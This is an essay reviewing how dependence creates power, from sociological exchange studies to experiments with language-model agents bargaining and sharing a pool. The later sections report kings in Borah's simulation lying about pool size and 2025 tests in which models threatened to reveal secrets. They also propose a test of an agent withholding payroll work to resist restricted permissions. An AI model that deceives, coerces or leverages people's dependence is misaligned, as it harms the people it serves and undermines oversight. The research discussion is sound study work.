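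Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi used a less obvious network in *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1983). Five people in a row, here called Ann, Ben, Carla, David and Eve, can make valuable deals only with their neighbours, and only one per round. Every valuable deal involves either Ben or David, so there can be at most two in a round, and at least one of Ann, Carla and Eve must go without. If Carla, in the middle, asks Ben for too much, he can turn to Ann, who has no other good partner. As the theory predicted, the people in Ben's and David's positions did best, even though Carla's position would have scored highest on standard measures of how central someone is in a network.

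Ben does well because others cannot easily do without him, which is different from being well connected. The same should hold for companies. A software company that exchanges data with hundreds of others may have little power if they can all bypass it.

Neuhofer and colleagues explain that the researchers limited the information given to participants in the 1983 experiment to reduce the influence of any preference for equal shares. This also meant that people could profit from a strong position without knowing they held one. Skvoretz and Zhang (1997) write in *Actors' responses to outcomes in exchange networks* that the leading theories assume people who keep getting deals raise their demands, and people who keep missing out lower theirs. Ben can do this without knowing what the network looks like, as long as he notices that his offers succeed and asks for a little more next time.

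Cook, Cheshire, Rice and colleagues (2013), in their handbook chapter *Social Exchange Theory*, call the link between network position and unequal rewards the most consistent finding in this research. Researchers agree much less about how large the inequality will be. Cook and Yamagishi proposed that two people settle on terms that make each depend equally on the other, which for a single pair amounts to Nash's equal split of the gain. Neuhofer and colleagues report that this theory ranked ninth of ten in a 2008 comparison by David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson. Willer had helped develop the top-ranked model, so a more independent comparison might be useful. Even so, the ranking is a reason to treat the prices of 15 and 40 in the bookkeeping example as rough guides.

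The theories disagree partly because networks differ in how harshly they exclude people. Neuhofer and colleagues describe strong-power networks, whose structure lets people in powerful positions take much more than others, and weak-power networks, where profits are more even. Willer and his co-authors found that power declines as a network becomes denser, meaning that more of its members can deal with one another.

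### Why people take less than they could

People in strong positions did not always take all they could get. To study the role of fairness, Cook and Emerson let participants learn how much everyone was earning. Once participants could see the inequality, those with the advantage used it less. Such restraint requires the stronger party to know how the weaker one is doing. A manager who raises the price for ten thousand customers may never find out how the increase affects any one of them.

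Commitment to a partner also limited the use of power. Some participants kept dealing with the same person and stopped looking for better offers. When a central person does this, the others no longer have to outbid one another for a deal, at least for a while. Lawler and Yoon, in *Commitment in exchange relations*, argued that repeated successful exchanges make people feel good, and that people then begin to see the relationship as worth keeping. In three experiments testing this explanation, participants tended to stay with a partner despite attractive alternatives, give each other token gifts and contribute to a new joint venture.

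However, Lawler and Yoon found that commitment develops more readily when partners are equally powerful and need each other a great deal. *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations* (1998) reports that good feelings created cohesion between equals but not between people of unequal power. Commitment therefore gives the least protection to people who depend heavily on a partner that hardly needs them. A shared group identity helped them more, because it reduced how far central people exploited the others, although it did not strengthen the bonds between individual pairs.

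Most of these experiments used binding agreements. Friends and co-workers often do each other favours without agreeing on what they will get in return, and the stronger party may then use its power less. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* reports a laboratory test of this idea. The results partly supported the researchers' specific predictions. A firm and its AI provider usually have a contract, so the results for binding agreements seem more relevant to them.

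Strong parties also seem reluctant to use threats. Linda Molm spent ten years studying coercive power, the ability to punish others or withhold rewards from them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Social Exchange Theory* (2018), people use it less often than the power to reward, especially if they already have the advantage. They seem to understand that others may consider coercion unjustified, and they fear retaliation. If the same is true of companies, a provider is more likely to raise its price, or reserve its best terms for customers who comply, than to threaten to stop a customer's payroll.

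The weaker parties can also act together, as Emerson suggested in his account of balancing operations. Neuhofer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cook and Gillmore (1984) let two weak participants form a coalition against a stronger one. They often did so, and more often when the imbalance was greater. The strong participant and the coalition then earned nearly the same amount, though the coalition's members had to share theirs. A large group, such as ten thousand customers, would find it harder to organise than two participants in a laboratory.

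All of these experiments involved small groups trading under artificial rules. In 1978 Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied Emerson's idea to organisations, calling it resource dependence theory. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, summarise its advice to managers, which is to reduce dependence by whatever means constrains them least. Keeping alternative suppliers constrains them little, forming a joint venture more, and merging with the supplier most.

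The early studies seemed to confirm the theory. For example, mergers were more common between industries that traded with each other. But Davis and Cobb object that researchers compared whole industries, and what is true of industries may not be true of firms. They illustrate this with an older study that found higher literacy rates in U.S. states with more immigrants, even though immigrants were less literate on average than native-born citizens. Studies of individual workplaces avoid this problem because the researcher can see who depends on whom.

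### The maintenance workers in the tobacco factories

The sociologist Michel Crozier studied the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). Rules covered almost everything there. Seniority largely decided who got which job, and supervisors could do little to reward or punish anyone. But no rule could determine when a machine would break down or how long the repair would take.

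Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines. When a machine stopped for long, the production workers who operated it had to make up the lost output or move to another job. They were not supposed to attempt repairs themselves, and the maintenance workers strongly objected if they tried. The supervisors knew too little about the machines to judge whether a repair had needed a whole afternoon.

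The maintenance workers took care to remain the only ones who could do this, which in Emerson's terms denied the factory alternatives. Drawings and written instructions had disappeared from the workshops. The men adjusted the machines by methods they had worked out themselves and taught newcomers in person. An outsider therefore could not learn the work from a manual, and an engineer had nothing to check it against.

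They received independence in return. Supervisors left them alone and avoided reprimanding them. Production workers were careful to stay on good terms with them, though many resented having to. The men had considerable power inside the workshop but little beyond it. Higher pay was harder to get because it depended on rules for the whole monopoly, which no factory manager could change.

Crozier concluded that people gain power by controlling whatever remains uncertain for others. The factories' rules were supposed to remove arbitrary power, but they left breakdowns as almost the only uncertainty, which made the people who dealt with them more important. The evidence comes from one organisation, and Crozier chose this interpretation after seeing how the factories worked. Still, the missing manuals are hard to explain unless the maintenance workers had something to gain from their absence.

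### Power at the bottom of the hierarchy

David Mechanic, another sociologist, collected similar cases in *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations* (1962). He used "lower participants" to mean people with little formal authority, such as secretaries, hospital attendants and prisoners. He argued that they gain power by controlling access to information, people and "instrumentalities", such as equipment and money.

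One of his examples came from a mental hospital. The ward doctors had limited time, often left after a short period, and disliked the administrative work. The attendants took over much of it, and the doctors came to rely on them. If a doctor refused to cooperate, the attendants could withhold information about patients or let the patients bring all their requests to the doctor directly. The attendants had enough power to obstruct reforms that the hospital's leaders wanted.

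Mechanic hypothesised from such cases that people have more power if they have expertise that is hard to replace, if they have been in the organisation longer, and if they can form coalitions. He also suggested that they gain power by putting effort into things their superiors do not care to do. For example, university secretaries often decide how to allocate supplies or deal with student complaints because the professors would rather not. The secretary may not have planned this, and the professors may be glad of it until they disagree with a decision. Mechanic offered these as ideas for others to test, and his examples show that such power is possible but not how common it is.

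### Which departments have the most power

In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), Hickson, Hinings, Lee, Schneck and Pennings developed a more general theory to explain why some departments of an organisation have more power than others. They identified three conditions.

The first is coping with uncertainty. To become powerful, a department has to deal with an uncertain situation, not just face it, so that other departments can carry on with their work. A marketing department might do this by keeping orders steady, forecasting a fall in sales, or finding new customers after sales fall.

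The theory also includes centrality, which has two parts. Pervasiveness is how many other departments a department's work connects with, and immediacy is how quickly and severely the organisation's output would suffer if that work stopped. A brewery's accounts office may deal with every department, but the brewery could keep making beer for some time without it. If the workers who run the vats walked out, production would stop almost at once.

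Finally, a department has more power if others cannot easily replace it. A department can weaken its position by making its work routine, because routine work is easier to hand to someone else. Crozier's maintenance workers avoided this by keeping their methods unwritten.

Hinings, Hickson, Pennings and Schneck tested the theory in *Structural Conditions of Intraorganizational Power* (1974). They studied four departments (engineering, marketing, production and accounting) in each of seven organisations, most of them breweries. They used interviews and questionnaires to measure each department's power and how far it met the theory's conditions.

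Coping with uncertainty was most strongly associated with power, followed by immediacy, difficulty of replacement, and pervasiveness. The conditions worked in combination, so a department that did well on only one was unlikely to be the most powerful.

This evidence is useful because it compares the conditions with one another, which a single case cannot do. But 28 departments are few for ranking four conditions, and all the organisations were manufacturers. The researchers also measured power and its supposed causes at about the same time. A department that was already powerful may have been able to claim the important problems for itself, in which case its power was partly a cause of the conditions rather than a result of them.

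### Replacing an AI agent

An AI agent should have less power than a maintenance worker in a tobacco factory if we consider only how hard each is to replace. Training a new maintenance worker took a long time, but a provider can start another copy of its bookkeeping agent almost immediately. If one copy refused to run the payroll until the managers met some demand, the provider could shut it down and use another.

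The firm can't do this on its own, because it gets its copies from the provider. Copying therefore strengthens the provider's position against the agent but does not help the firm against the provider. A new copy doesn't always solve the problem, either. If the agent misunderstands a foreign tax rule, another copy of the same model probably will too. A new maintenance worker would at least have brought different habits and experience.

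Another difference is that one model may keep the books of ten thousand firms. To all stop work at once, human bookkeepers at those firms would have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust each other to follow it. A single faulty update could stop every copy of the model on the same day.

This also affects what an alternative is worth. In the earlier example, the firm's former bookkeepers were worth 70 to it if they would come back when asked. That may be realistic if only one firm is looking for bookkeepers. If ten thousand firms each need three in the same week, far fewer than 30,000 may be available. The value of the firm's alternative could then fall from 70 to 20 or less, even if the firm had planned carefully and the agents did not want anything.

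### Work that managers cannot check

Crozier's maintenance workers guarded their knowledge, whereas an agent will usually explain how it enters an invoice if someone asks. This should make the firm less dependent than the tobacco factory was, provided someone can tell whether the explanation is correct. Once the bookkeepers have left, the managers are in much the same position as the supervisors who could not judge a repair.

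The agent's work may be hard to inspect for other reasons. It might make thousands of entries a week, more than anyone at the firm would read. Some of its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an auditor could look up. Somebody had to make an effort to keep others ignorant in the tobacco factories, but the firm's managers can become just as ignorant simply by not keeping up.

An agent can also meet the conditions in strategic contingencies theory without having a motive. An agent that sorts routine receipts is easy to replace and should create little dependence. One that also handles unexpected tax demands copes with uncertainty, and one that runs the payroll has high immediacy because people notice within days if it stops. If the brewery results carry over, a firm should worry more about tasks like these last two than about how many tasks it has given to agents.

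Mechanic's point about effort also applies to agents, since it depends on what work superiors want to do. Managers who find accounts dull may hand them to an agent as readily as the hospital doctors handed over their paperwork. His point about length of service applies too, because an agent's records accumulate the firm's history.

### Where motives matter

Participants in the exchange experiments gained from strong positions they did not know they had. All of them had a reason to want more, because the experimenters rewarded them for getting better deals. People with such a reason can therefore benefit from a strong position without a plan or any understanding of the network. The experiments did not test what happens when the person in the strong position has nothing to gain, so they do not show that the position is enough by itself.

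An agent could still exploit a position on someone else's behalf. Suppose a provider tells its agent to negotiate renewals at the best price it can get. The agent raises its price whenever customers accept and lowers it when they leave. It will end up charging the most dependent customers more, even if it doesn't know why they accept and has no aims beyond its instructions. The motive is the provider's, and the agent only has to respond to success and failure, as Ben did.

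Motives played a larger part in Crozier's factories. The maintenance workers valued their independence, so they had a reason to withhold instructions and to object when others touched the machines. An AI agent that didn't want independence would have no reason to conceal its methods or resist the firm's attempts to train a replacement. The firm might depend on it just as much, but would find it easier to reduce that dependence. Experiments on AI agents are needed to find out whether they behave this way.

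Managers may change their plans to suit an agent even when the agent wants nothing. For example, they might postpone a reorganisation because they fear that the agent will make mistakes with the new accounts. The supervisors who did not dare to reprimand a maintenance worker also acted out of fear, but they were yielding to people who could make their lives difficult, while the managers are only working around the limits of a tool. The managers lose some freedom, but nobody gains power over them unless the provider learns of their fear and exploits it.

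In Cook and Emerson's experiments, people in the stronger position held back when they saw the inequality and cared about it. A billing system that suspends accounts after a missed payment has no such motive for restraint, and the person who set it up may never hear from the firm. People at the provider could still intervene or program the system to be lenient, but they would have to think of it.

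Attachment, by contrast, might need feelings only on the customer's side. Someone who has worked with an agent for two years may like it and stay with it even if a better one appears. Lawler and Yoon's experiments had people on both sides of the exchange, so we cannot tell from them how strong a one-sided attachment can become. If it becomes strong, customers will accept worse terms than they could demand given their alternatives.

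## Experiments in which AI agents hold power over other agents

People in exchange experiments often took less than their position allowed. Researchers have put language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in comparable positions, where they buy from, sell to or share a resource with other agents. In most of these experiments the agent represents a fictional company, so any advantage it takes goes to that company.

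### The hold-up experiment

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would exploit a partner that had already invested. The games were run in October 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. One agent sold a piece of equipment to the other, and each was prompted to maximize its company's profit.

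In one scenario, an aquarium wants a seawater treatment unit. The seller can spend $8,000, which it cannot recover, to adapt the unit to fittings in the aquarium's tank walls. A standard unit is worth $10,000 to the aquarium and an adapted one $22,000, and nobody else would pay anything for either. Adapting the unit therefore adds $12,000 of value at a cost of $8,000, a net gain of $4,000 for the two companies to share.

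Without a contract, the buyer names a price after the seller decides whether to adapt, and the seller can only accept or refuse. This exposes the seller to hold-up. Once the seller has spent the $8,000, a buyer that cares only about profit will offer about $1,000, so a seller that foresees this will not adapt.

Yao and colleagues compared five sets of rules. They took four of the sets, and the numbers, from an experiment with people that the economists Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz published in 2011.

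With a fixed price, the buyer has to pay $15,000 whatever the seller does, so the seller has no reason to adapt the unit. A buyer that expects to pay $15,000 for a unit worth $10,000 refuses to sign. In theory, an option works better because the buyer sees the unit before deciding whether to buy it for $15,000, and no sale can take place if it declines. The buyer will buy only an adapted unit, so the seller adapts and earns $7,000 after costs. If the option is renegotiable, the seller should lose this protection, because the buyer can let the option lapse and offer $1,000 instead. The fifth set of rules has no contract, but the prompt mentions $15,000 as a common price for such units.

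| Rules | Investment predicted by theory | Human pairs that invested | Agent pairs that invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| No contract, $15,000 mentioned as a common price | No | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | No | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at $15,000, no renegotiation | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at $15,000, renegotiation allowed | No | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents played 1,440 games, 288 under each set of rules. It made no difference which model was selling, or whether Sol was playing against Opus or another copy of itself.

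People and agents differed most under the renegotiable option. Of 64 human pairs, 43 invested, even though the buyer could offer almost nothing afterwards. Concern for the other person's earnings does not easily explain this, because fewer pairs invested without a contract, where buyers had the same freedom. Hoppe and Schmitz argued that people treated the contract as a reference point for what each side deserved. Neither the renegotiable option nor the mention of a common price had any such effect on the agents. One Opus seller said it did not adapt because the buyer would do better to decline the option and offer about zero, "which I would accept".

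No seller adapted the unit in these games, so no buyer could exploit a seller that had. Yao and colleagues therefore asked separate buyer agents what they would pay, and told some of them that the seller had already adapted the unit. None of these buyers used the renegotiable option. None offered more than $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000, or for one worth $66,000 in the scenarios where the researchers had tripled all the amounts, so the sellers had been right to expect nothing for their investment.

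The instruction to maximize profit might have caused this behaviour, so the researchers ran more games with and without it. They also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue, in case the question prompted them to calculate. Without the instruction, every seller still adapted under the option that ruled out renegotiation, and none did under the renegotiable option or without a contract. But the prompts still described each model as a company's sales or procurement agent and stated the outcomes in money, so the role may still have implied that the goal was profit. The games don't show how an agent would behave if a company asked it to look after a long-term relationship.

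The models might also have remembered from textbooks that options protect investment. To check, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that this answer would be wrong. In one version, a standard unit is worth $14,000 and the option price is $10,000. The buyer will use the option anyway, so a seller that adapts wastes its money. None of the 48 sellers in games of this kind adapted. In other games, adapting would have won the sale but at a loss. Only nine of these reached the seller's decision, all with Opus selling, and Opus never adapted. The agents therefore seem to have worked from the payoffs, although there is less evidence for Sol.

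Finally, the researchers let the investor set the price. The agent was a buyer that could invest, and a simple pricing program acted as the seller. In one case, a film studio could spend $15,000, $30,000 or $45,000 on fittings for a motion-capture service. The first $15,000 would raise the value of the service by $65,000, the second by $22,500 and the third by only $5,000, so $30,000 was the most profitable investment if the studio kept the gains. When the program set the price, it took nearly all the gains, and Opus and Sol invested nothing. When they set the price themselves, they invested the most profitable amount. They made no mistakes in 768 decisions.

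Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much worse when they could set the price. The best attainable profit averaged $137,000. Luna fell about $89,000 short of that and Haiku about $32,000, mostly because they offered the program far more than the minimum it would have accepted. They had as much power as Opus and Sol but failed to use it. A supplier that gets good terms from such an agent might mistake this for fairness, then get worse terms when the customer switches to a better model.

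All the games between agents were one-shot, and the prompts said that the two companies would never deal with each other again. In a lasting relationship, a buyer that pays $1,000 for this year's adapted unit is unlikely to get one next year, and other suppliers may hear about it. One-shot games cannot show whether agents would hold back for these reasons. Hoppe and Schmitz's pairs also played only once, however, so the lack of future dealings does not explain why people invested and agents didn't. The comparison has other weaknesses, since the people and the agents faced different procedures and incentives, and the main result comes from only two models.

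If the result holds more widely, companies that rely on a partner's sense of fairness will lose some protection when the partner hands its negotiations to an agent. The remedy that worked in the experiment may be hard to reproduce outside it. Once a real buyer has let its option lapse, both sides would gain from a new deal, because the seller is left with a unit that nobody else wants. The game's rules made such a deal impossible, but real companies would need a way to commit to refusing one.

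### Bosses and kings

In the simulation in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), agents do have future earnings to protect. The simulation is based on a laboratory experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and each can normally take up to $30 a round. Whatever they leave then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good. Together they can therefore take $60 a round without running out.

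An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of the total that all four agents leave. If it takes another $3, it gains $1 and loses 75 cents, so it comes out 25 cents ahead. Each of the other three agents loses 75 cents.

Borah tested eleven models in four games, with five runs of each. In the first game, the agents are equals and choose at the same time how much to take from a pool. In the second, one agent is a "boss", who chooses last and sees what the "workers" have taken, but can take no more than $30. In the third, a "king" chooses last and can take everything the "peasants" have left. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool at the start of each round, and may lie about it.

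| Game | Runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds | Models whose pool lasted in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Equals | 52 of 55 | All except o4-mini |
| Boss | 36 of 55 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral-Large-3, Gemma-3-27B, Gemini-3.1-Flash |
| King | 15 of 55 | GPT-4o, Gemini-3.1-Flash |
| King who may lie | 7 of 55 | None |

The boss and the king differ only in how much they can take. More than twice as many runs lasted to the end with the $30 limit as without it, although nothing had changed the models' goals or made them fairer.

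A few models limited what they took even as kings. GPT-4o usually took a modest amount until the last round and then about $75. In its reasoning before that last choice, it wrote that there was no longer any future pool to protect. Gemini-3.1-Flash took about 15% of what the peasants left, even though the peasants took more than their sustainable share every round. DeepSeek-V3.2 sustained the pool in three runs out of five, and o3 in two.

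This restraint did not always carry over to the game with announcements. Gemini-3.1-Flash's pool collapsed after three rounds in every run, and GPT-4o's lasted in only three of five runs. In the six models for which Borah counted false announcements, kings misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, mostly understating it so that the peasants would take less. The prompt had told the kings that the figure did not have to be true. In these six models, the ability to lie gave kings a larger share but did not detectably shorten the life of the pool.

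The word "king" might itself have encouraged greed, so Borah repeated the third game with neutral labels, using GPT-4o, which had held back, and GPT-4o-mini, which had not. Both models behaved much as before.

It is less clear that the greedy kings exploited their position skillfully, because they also hurt themselves. GPT-4o-mini's king emptied the pool in the first round of every run of the third game, and its four agents earned about $42 in total, compared with about $953 for GPT-4o's four agents. Six of the models also took a separate test on whether taking the maximum now or a sustainable amount earns more over several rounds. All six answered at least 92% of the questions correctly, but most did not follow the better plan as kings. The prompts may partly explain this, because they gave the formula for "this month" and set no overall goal. The peasants were left with an empty pool whether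 the king had planned badly or was greedy.

In Cox, Ostrom and Walker's experiment, human kings took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o took $17.40 in its first round, o3 took $12.60 and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. The human kings played only one round, so they had no future income to protect by holding back. GPT-4o stopped holding back in the last round, so its earlier restraint is weaker evidence of fairness than theirs.

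The peasants in this simulation cannot move to another pool, agree on a joint response or punish the king, so they cannot use Emerson's ways of correcting an imbalance. The bookkeeping firm, by contrast, could hire a bookkeeper or change providers, even if doing so is expensive. Borah's results are therefore a better guide to what happens when people can no longer end their dependence than to the risks for a customer who can still leave. A version in which peasants could pay to move to another pool would be closer to the firm's situation and would test whether kings take less when their subjects can leave.

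The king's power also has a different source from the provider's. The peasants depend on the king only to leave something in the pool, whereas the firm depends on its provider to supply a service.

### Bargaining over a supply contract

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies negotiations in which either side can refuse a deal. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer can resell them for $60 each. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and can add messages to argue their case. If they don't agree within ten rounds, both get nothing.

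A deal loses value with each further round, and the prompts include the rate of loss for both sides. A patient agent keeps 90% of the deal's value each round, while the least patient one keeps only 40%. The patient side therefore has an advantage, like a provider that can wait when its customer must pay wages on Friday.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and obtained 95.4% of the possible gain, before counting losses from delay. They needed about three rounds on average, while game theory predicts one or two.

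The patient side did not take as much as theory predicts. When the seller was patient and the buyer was not, the buyer should have received about 13% of the gain but received 40%. With the roles reversed, the buyer should have received about 91% but received 71%. In the hold-up experiment, by contrast, buyers offered almost nothing. One reason may be that the best offer there takes only a step or two to work out, while Liang and Xu's agents had to deal with hidden information and several rounds of counteroffers. Liang and Xu's models were also all older.

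*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) also found that agents based on GPT-4o tended to make generous offers that the other side was likely to accept, while people tried to keep exchanges fair. The agents could still earn about as much as people did. So not all AI agents bargain hard, and an agent that does in one game may not in another.

An agent's share of the gain depended partly on how capable it was. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35% of the gain. When they swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52% as the buyer. Some of the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for the company they represented, against the instructions in their prompt. This happened in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations with itself and in none of the negotiations between copies of the strongest models.

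The company that made the model also mattered. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Matches between the three companies' strongest models suggest that Qwen's high figure reflects weak selling rather than tough buying. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the other two, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as a seller and won 67% as a buyer. Liang and Xu could not determine which differences in training caused this.

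The companies could also influence the result through the prompt, which assigned each side a level of patience. The main factors in the design together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, so the outcome of any single negotiation remained hard to predict. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

A company can also tell its agent to act more or less patiently than the company is. Where delay cost the company 10% a round, sellers did best on average when the prompt gave the true figure, whichever model they used. But for five of the nine models, buyers did better if the prompt made them less patient than the company was. The form of communication also affected some models' results. When GPT-5-mini bargained against itself, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% when Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers.

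A firm that negotiates through an agent therefore depends on it for the terms it gets from everyone else. If the provider replaces the model, the firm's share may change without anyone intending it, and the managers would hardly notice from one contract. The problem would be more obvious if they used the provider's agent to negotiate their contract renewal with that provider.

Liang and Xu's experiment does not show how much it would help an agent to have better alternatives. They set both sides' alternatives to zero, so no agent could threaten to deal with someone else. In the bookkeeping example, this would mean that every firm had already dismissed its bookkeepers and no rival provider existed.

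### Whether agents use human dependence for their own aims

An agent that bargains hard for its employer may still have no aims of its own. To show that an agent uses people's dependence on it for its own ends, an experiment would have to give it work that people need and cannot easily get elsewhere. The agent would then have to withhold this work, or threaten to, until they gave it a benefit that nobody had told it to seek, such as wider permissions or a promise not to replace it.

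None of the three experiments meets this description. The buyers in the hold-up experiment held back money, and the profit went to the companies they represented. Liang and Xu's agents could refuse a deal, but they too acted for a company. Borah's kings come closest, because their payoffs were their own within the game. But the researcher assigned those payoffs, and the kings took from a shared pool without making demands of anyone. And in all three experiments, the weaker party was another AI agent.

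One search of preprints in October 2026 found no experiment in which an agent tried to gain something for itself by withholding work that people needed. The search did not cover news reports or AI companies' safety reports, so such an experiment may exist. One of the nearest results, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), is about agents that receive threats. One of its prompts tells a model to act only for its user, ignore threats that would do little harm, and give in to highly effective ones. An agent acting for a firm under such instructions might give in to a provider's threat, but it would not be making threats itself.

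Tests from 2025 in which models threatened to reveal a person's secret suggest that a model can make a threat nobody asked it to make. The tests are sometimes also taken as evidence that agents will use whatever power they have, but the models' power came from knowing a secret. Unlike power from dependence, it remains even if the victim finds a perfect substitute for the agent.

To test whether an agent exploits dependence, researchers could have it run the payroll of a simulated firm and let it discover that the managers plan to restrict its permissions. In half of the runs, the firm would still have bookkeepers who could take over that day, and in the other half it would have nobody. If the agent made demands only when the firm had nobody else, that would be good evidence that it was exploiting the firm's dependence. If it made them equally often in both cases, the researchers would have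 to look for another explanation.

Researchers would also need to check why the agent stopped work. An agent might halt the payroll because it suspects fraud, or because it has misread a rule. The firm's employees would go unpaid either way, but if the agent resumes work once someone clears up the problem, and asks for nothing in return, it has not used their dependence to gain anything.

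## Trials with people: what happens when the assistant is taken away or resists being left

No experimenter seems to have let an agent withhold work that people needed, but several have taken an AI assistant away from people who had been using it. These trials measure how well people can still do the work themselves. The bookkeeping firm could have kept its three bookkeepers and still lost its alternative to the agent, though more slowly, if they had stopped practising or if new recruits had never learned the work because the agent always did it. Most of the trials used chat assistants that answer questions, not agents that carry out whole tasks.

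### Working without the assistant

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested AI tutors with students at a high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand students from about fifty classrooms in grades nine to eleven took part, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. They had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, they first practised mathematics they had already covered in class, with their notes and textbook at hand, and then took an exam without any resources. For the practice, the researchers randomly gave some students "GPT Base", a chat program that resembled ordinary ChatGPT, others "GPT Tutor", which had extra instructions to protect learning, and the rest no AI.

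Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems but 17% worse on the exam. If the control group had averaged 60 marks, the GPT Base students would have averaged about 50. The researchers report that the exam difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study carried out at Anthropic, which sells AI assistants. The programmers used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half of them could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that was able to write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

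Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, while the others averaged 67%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). With only 26 people in each group, this estimate is rough, and the data are reasonably consistent with an effect between about 0.2 and 1.3. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

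*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three larger trials, in which 1,222 people recruited online solved fraction problems or answered questions about short texts. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5, and in the fraction trials they could type "answer?" to get the solution. The researchers removed the assistant without warning before the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and because there was no penalty for a wrong answer, the researchers counted skipping as giving up.

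| Trial | People analysed | Correct after losing AI | Correct without ever having AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first fraction trial probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group. In the next trial, the researchers tested everyone before providing the assistant, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

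That smaller gap was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36), and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. In the reading trial, the gap in correct answers was 0.42 standard deviations (interval 0.11 to 0.73), and people who had lost the assistant also skipped significantly more.

The lower scores may only reflect missed practice, not forgotten skills, because the control groups had just spent the session practising while many of the others had been copying answers. The distinction makes little difference to a firm in an emergency, since a recruit who never learned to run the payroll and a bookkeeper who has forgotten how are equally unable to do it.

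Some people were no worse off after such a trial. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), an assistant improved participants' play in a game while they had it, but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. However, among the 97 participants analyzed, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse alone (correlation −0.31).

### Help that left people able to manage

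GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, more than GPT Base did, but its users did only about as well on the exam as students who had never had AI. Bastani and colleagues wrote GPT Tutor's instructions with advice from teachers, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Students with GPT Base often asked it for solutions and copied them, while those with GPT Tutor were more likely to ask for help or try an answer themselves.

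In a later study, Hamsa Bastani and her co-authors followed chess club members for three months. According to Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's magazine, players who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30%, while those who got help only when the program offered it improved by 64%. Bastani compares the on-demand tutor to a jar of cookies in the kitchen, because students overuse it even when they know it holds them back.

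How people chose to use the assistant also seems to matter. In the second fraction trial, 61% of those with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, the four who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. The two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored highest, at 86%.

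These comparisons are weaker evidence than the Turkish trial because people picked their own way of working. The programmers who asked about concepts may have been more interested in Trio. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in earlier test scores between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints. That makes a difference in initial skill less likely, but the two groups could still have differed in diligence. The same doubt applies to the disc game, where participants who thought aloud in at least 40% of their turns beat the control group by 1.78 discs per game once they played alone.

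If the design of an assistant affects how much its users learn, the provider affects how easily they can leave, even if it doesn't intend to. Customers may prefer an assistant that gives complete answers at once, and a provider that offers one may leave them less able to do without it.

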